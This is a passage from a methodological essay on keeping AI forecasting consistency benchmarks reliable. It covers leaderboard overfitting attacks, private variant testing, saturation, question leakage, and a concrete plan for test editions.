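Publishing a score for every relation type makes the problem worse. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the Ladder's protection can fail when a benchmark reports several criteria. A submission that isn't the best overall may still be the best under some weighting of the criteria, so the organiser has to release new information far more often. The required sample still grows with log k if the number of criteria is fixed, but it grows with the square root of k once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple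 of log k. The proof doesn't specify the constants, so we can't use it to determine whether ten relation types are too many.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked snapshots of four language-model benchmarks. They submitted systems that sent each prompt to one of two models at random, then combined the successful systems by majority vote. In one version, the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw the separate task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. With the overall score, the attacker's final system ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. With the task scores, this happened in 95% of trials. On HELM Lite, a collection of language tasks, the share rose from 1% to 99%.

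These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions. Allouah and Duchi cite an analysis of over a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little sign of severe overfitting, and they leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), however, argues that a popular benchmark becomes less reliable as a test even if everyone acts in good faith, because researchers keep the methods that happen to suit it.

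Developers with a commercial interest do try many variants. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on anonymous models' answers, before releasing Llama 4. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor on the same site.) If 27 variants are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will be about two standard errors too good. For a failure rate of 40% on 1,500 independent tuples, that is a false improvement of 2.5 percentage points. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time per developer.

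### Rules that a model can learn

A larger pool only makes the tuples harder to memorise. A developer can still train on a known relation type, however many tuples the pool contains.

*BeyondBench* shows how quickly a model can learn a type of task. Srivastava and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 66,000 generated problems, none of which were in the test. Its accuracy rose from 36% to 57%, and more than half of the gain came from the first 13,200 problems. They count this as genuine learning, which is reasonable for arithmetic and puzzles, since the test is meant to measure how well the model solves them. But in a consistency test, a model can learn to make its answers consistent without forecasting any better.

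| Remedy | Against memorised tuples | Against repeated tuning | Against learned rules | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret subset | Yes, while it is secret | Yes, if the tester releases few scores | No | Testing a hosted model exposes the questions |
| Rolling renewal | Yes, if the events are new | Yes, if each round gets new tuples | No | Editions differ in difficulty |
| Generation on demand | Yes for exact tuples | Yes, if each round gets new tuples | No | Developers can run the generator too |
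| Adversarial selection | Partly | No | Partly | Collects noise and faulty tuples |
| Withheld relation types | Yes | Yes, if the tester releases few scores | Yes, until developers know them | Good new rules are scarce |

There is little evidence that keeping test questions secret keeps a benchmark useful. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and rated 29 as highly saturated, meaning that the five best models scored too closely to be separated reliably. Private benchmarks did no better than public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, so the comparison could have missed a large benefit. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of private benchmarks that are saturated would run from 7% to 93%.

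A secret question set also becomes less secret the first time a tester uses it on a commercial model, because the questions go to the developer's servers. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data this way. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. A developer can promise not to store the questions, but a tester usually can't verify that it hasn't stored them.

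The tester can at least control what developers learn from the scores. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a method in which an analyst works on open data and checks each result against a hidden set. If the results on the two sets agree closely, the analyst learns only that they agree. Similarly, a consistency tester could let developers tune on old, published tuples and tell them only whether their failure rate on the secret tuples is within, say, three points of their rate on the published ones.

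In Akhtar and colleagues' data, 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the 43% alone suggests that renewing the pool every two years is too slow.

The pool also has to be renewed often enough to keep pace with tuning. LiveBench, one of the benchmarks that Allouah and Duchi attacked, regularly replaces its questions. But 2,048 submissions against a single snapshot still produced a gap of at least 10.5 percentage points between reused and held-out questions in one trial out of ten.

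Generating questions on demand works well against looking up answers. Web search raised GPT-5's score by 16 to 17 percentage points on three fixed mathematics tests, but by no more than 1.5 points on the hardest problems in *BeyondBench*, which are generated on demand. For forecasts, the closest equivalent is the stock-return events of Andrews and Sarkar. A generator that only recombines old events doesn't help much, for the reason given above.

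**Adversarial selection.** A second model that searches for checks the forecaster will fail may expose places where a learned rule breaks down, such as in long conditional questions, but it will also find failures due to chance. The random variation of the GPT-5.4 forecasting pipeline described earlier would alone make about 8% of negation pairs fail. A search through 10,000 pairs would therefore find about 800 failures even if the forecaster had no systematic inconsistency. If the tester asked those pairs again, only about 64 would fail a second time.

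The tester should therefore score only the new answers and have someone read the tuples, since faulty ones also end up among the failures. The search must treat all forecasters alike, because targeting one model's weaknesses will make that model look worse than the others. A fair method is to give the searching model the same number of attempts against each forecaster and compare how many confirmed violations it finds. These results can't replace the failure rate on random tuples, because they depend on how good the searching model is.

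**Withholding relation types** is the only remedy in the table that deals directly with learned rules. The linear program makes the supply of new types larger than it looks. Three events have eight possible combinations of outcomes, and every set of these combinations is itself an event, such as "exactly one of the three happens". This gives 2⁸ − 2 = 254 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones.

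Any four of the 254 events constrain one another, because four unrelated events would need 2⁴ = 16 combinations and only eight exist. There are about 169 million ways to choose four, and the linear program can score all of them without a new formula. Many would make awkward questions, so a tester would have to pick the natural ones. A developer could train on this generator too, but would have to teach the model to keep whole sets of probabilities consistent, which is harder than correcting ten familiar patterns.

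### A plan for one test

Suppose a tester wants to compare about ten forecasters every three months and distinguish a failure rate of 2% from one of 1%. All forecasters answer the same tuples in the same week. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, the tester needs the equivalent of about 1,220 independent tuples.

The tester writes related events in groups of three, such as three decisions that depend on the same election. Each group provides one tuple of each of the ten types. If tuples from the same group have a correlation of 0.2, ten of them provide as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6, independent tuples, so the test needs about 340 groups.

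The pool should start larger than the test needs, because some events will settle before a late entrant can take the test. If 3% of events settle each month, about 91% of the events will still be open after three months, and about 85% of the tuples will still be usable. The plan therefore starts with 420 groups.

| Part of the plan | Number for each edition |
|---|---|
| Groups of related events | 420 |
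| Events | 1,260 |
| Tuples of the ten known types | 4,200 |
| Equivalent independent tuples | 1,500 at the start, about 1,280 after three months |
| Hand-written tuples of withheld types | 180 |
| Random tuples for human review | 590 (59 of each known type) |
| Variants allowed per developer | 3, all published |
| Time until the next edition | 3 months |

If about 11% of drafts are accepted, as in Bosse and colleagues' work, 1,260 events would require about 12,000 drafts, or somewhat more because the events have to form related groups. The events should stay open for at least a year. The tester writes them shortly before each edition and doesn't copy wording from public forecasting platforms, so that even a recent model can't have trained on the questions.

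If the forecaster answers every question afresh for each tuple, one group needs 30 answers and the known types need 12,600 in total. To measure random variation, the tester asks the questions from 60 of the groups four more times, which adds 7,200 answers. The 180 hand-written tuples have their own unrelated events. That number was chosen because it is enough to tell 40% from 30% when two forecasters answer the same tuples. Writing them takes 90 hours at half an hour each, and a second person still has to check them.

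The human review takes about 49 hours, plus the time to read the tuples that the best forecasters fail. This is the main reason not to renew the test every month, since the random reviews alone would take nearly 600 hours a year.

Testing three variants from each of ten developers produces 30 failure rates. If the set counts as 1,500 independent tuples, there is a 95% probability that all 30 rates will be within about five percentage points of their true values. This holds because developers receive no scores until the edition closes. After that, the tester can safely publish results for each relation type, since the next edition uses new events. The old known-type tuples can become practice material, but the tester should keep the withheld types secret for as long as they are in use.

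A developer that has already received its scores can't enter a new model until the next edition. The wait is never longer than three months, but it loses some of the speed that is a consistency test's main advantage. The tester should release the next edition early if the tuples leak.

The correlation of 0.2 is the weakest assumption in the plan, and the tester can measure it with the first edition. If it is 0.4, the test will need about 660 groups to reach the same precision. The tester should also run the same two open models, unchanged, on every edition. If both models' failure rates rise by five percentage points, the new tuples are probably harder, and the tester should adjust other forecasters' scores by the same amount.

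The tester should decide in advance when to retire a relation type. One option is to adapt Akhtar and colleagues' index, which compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the standard error of that gap and rates a benchmark as highly saturated when the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors. They calculate the standard error partly from the number of questions, so their finding that larger benchmarks are less saturated partly results from how they calculate the index. A consistency tester should instead use the clustered standard error from the actual answers. If the gap for a relation type stays below 0.6 standard errors in two consecutive editions, the tester should replace it with one of the withheld types and write a new type to withhold.
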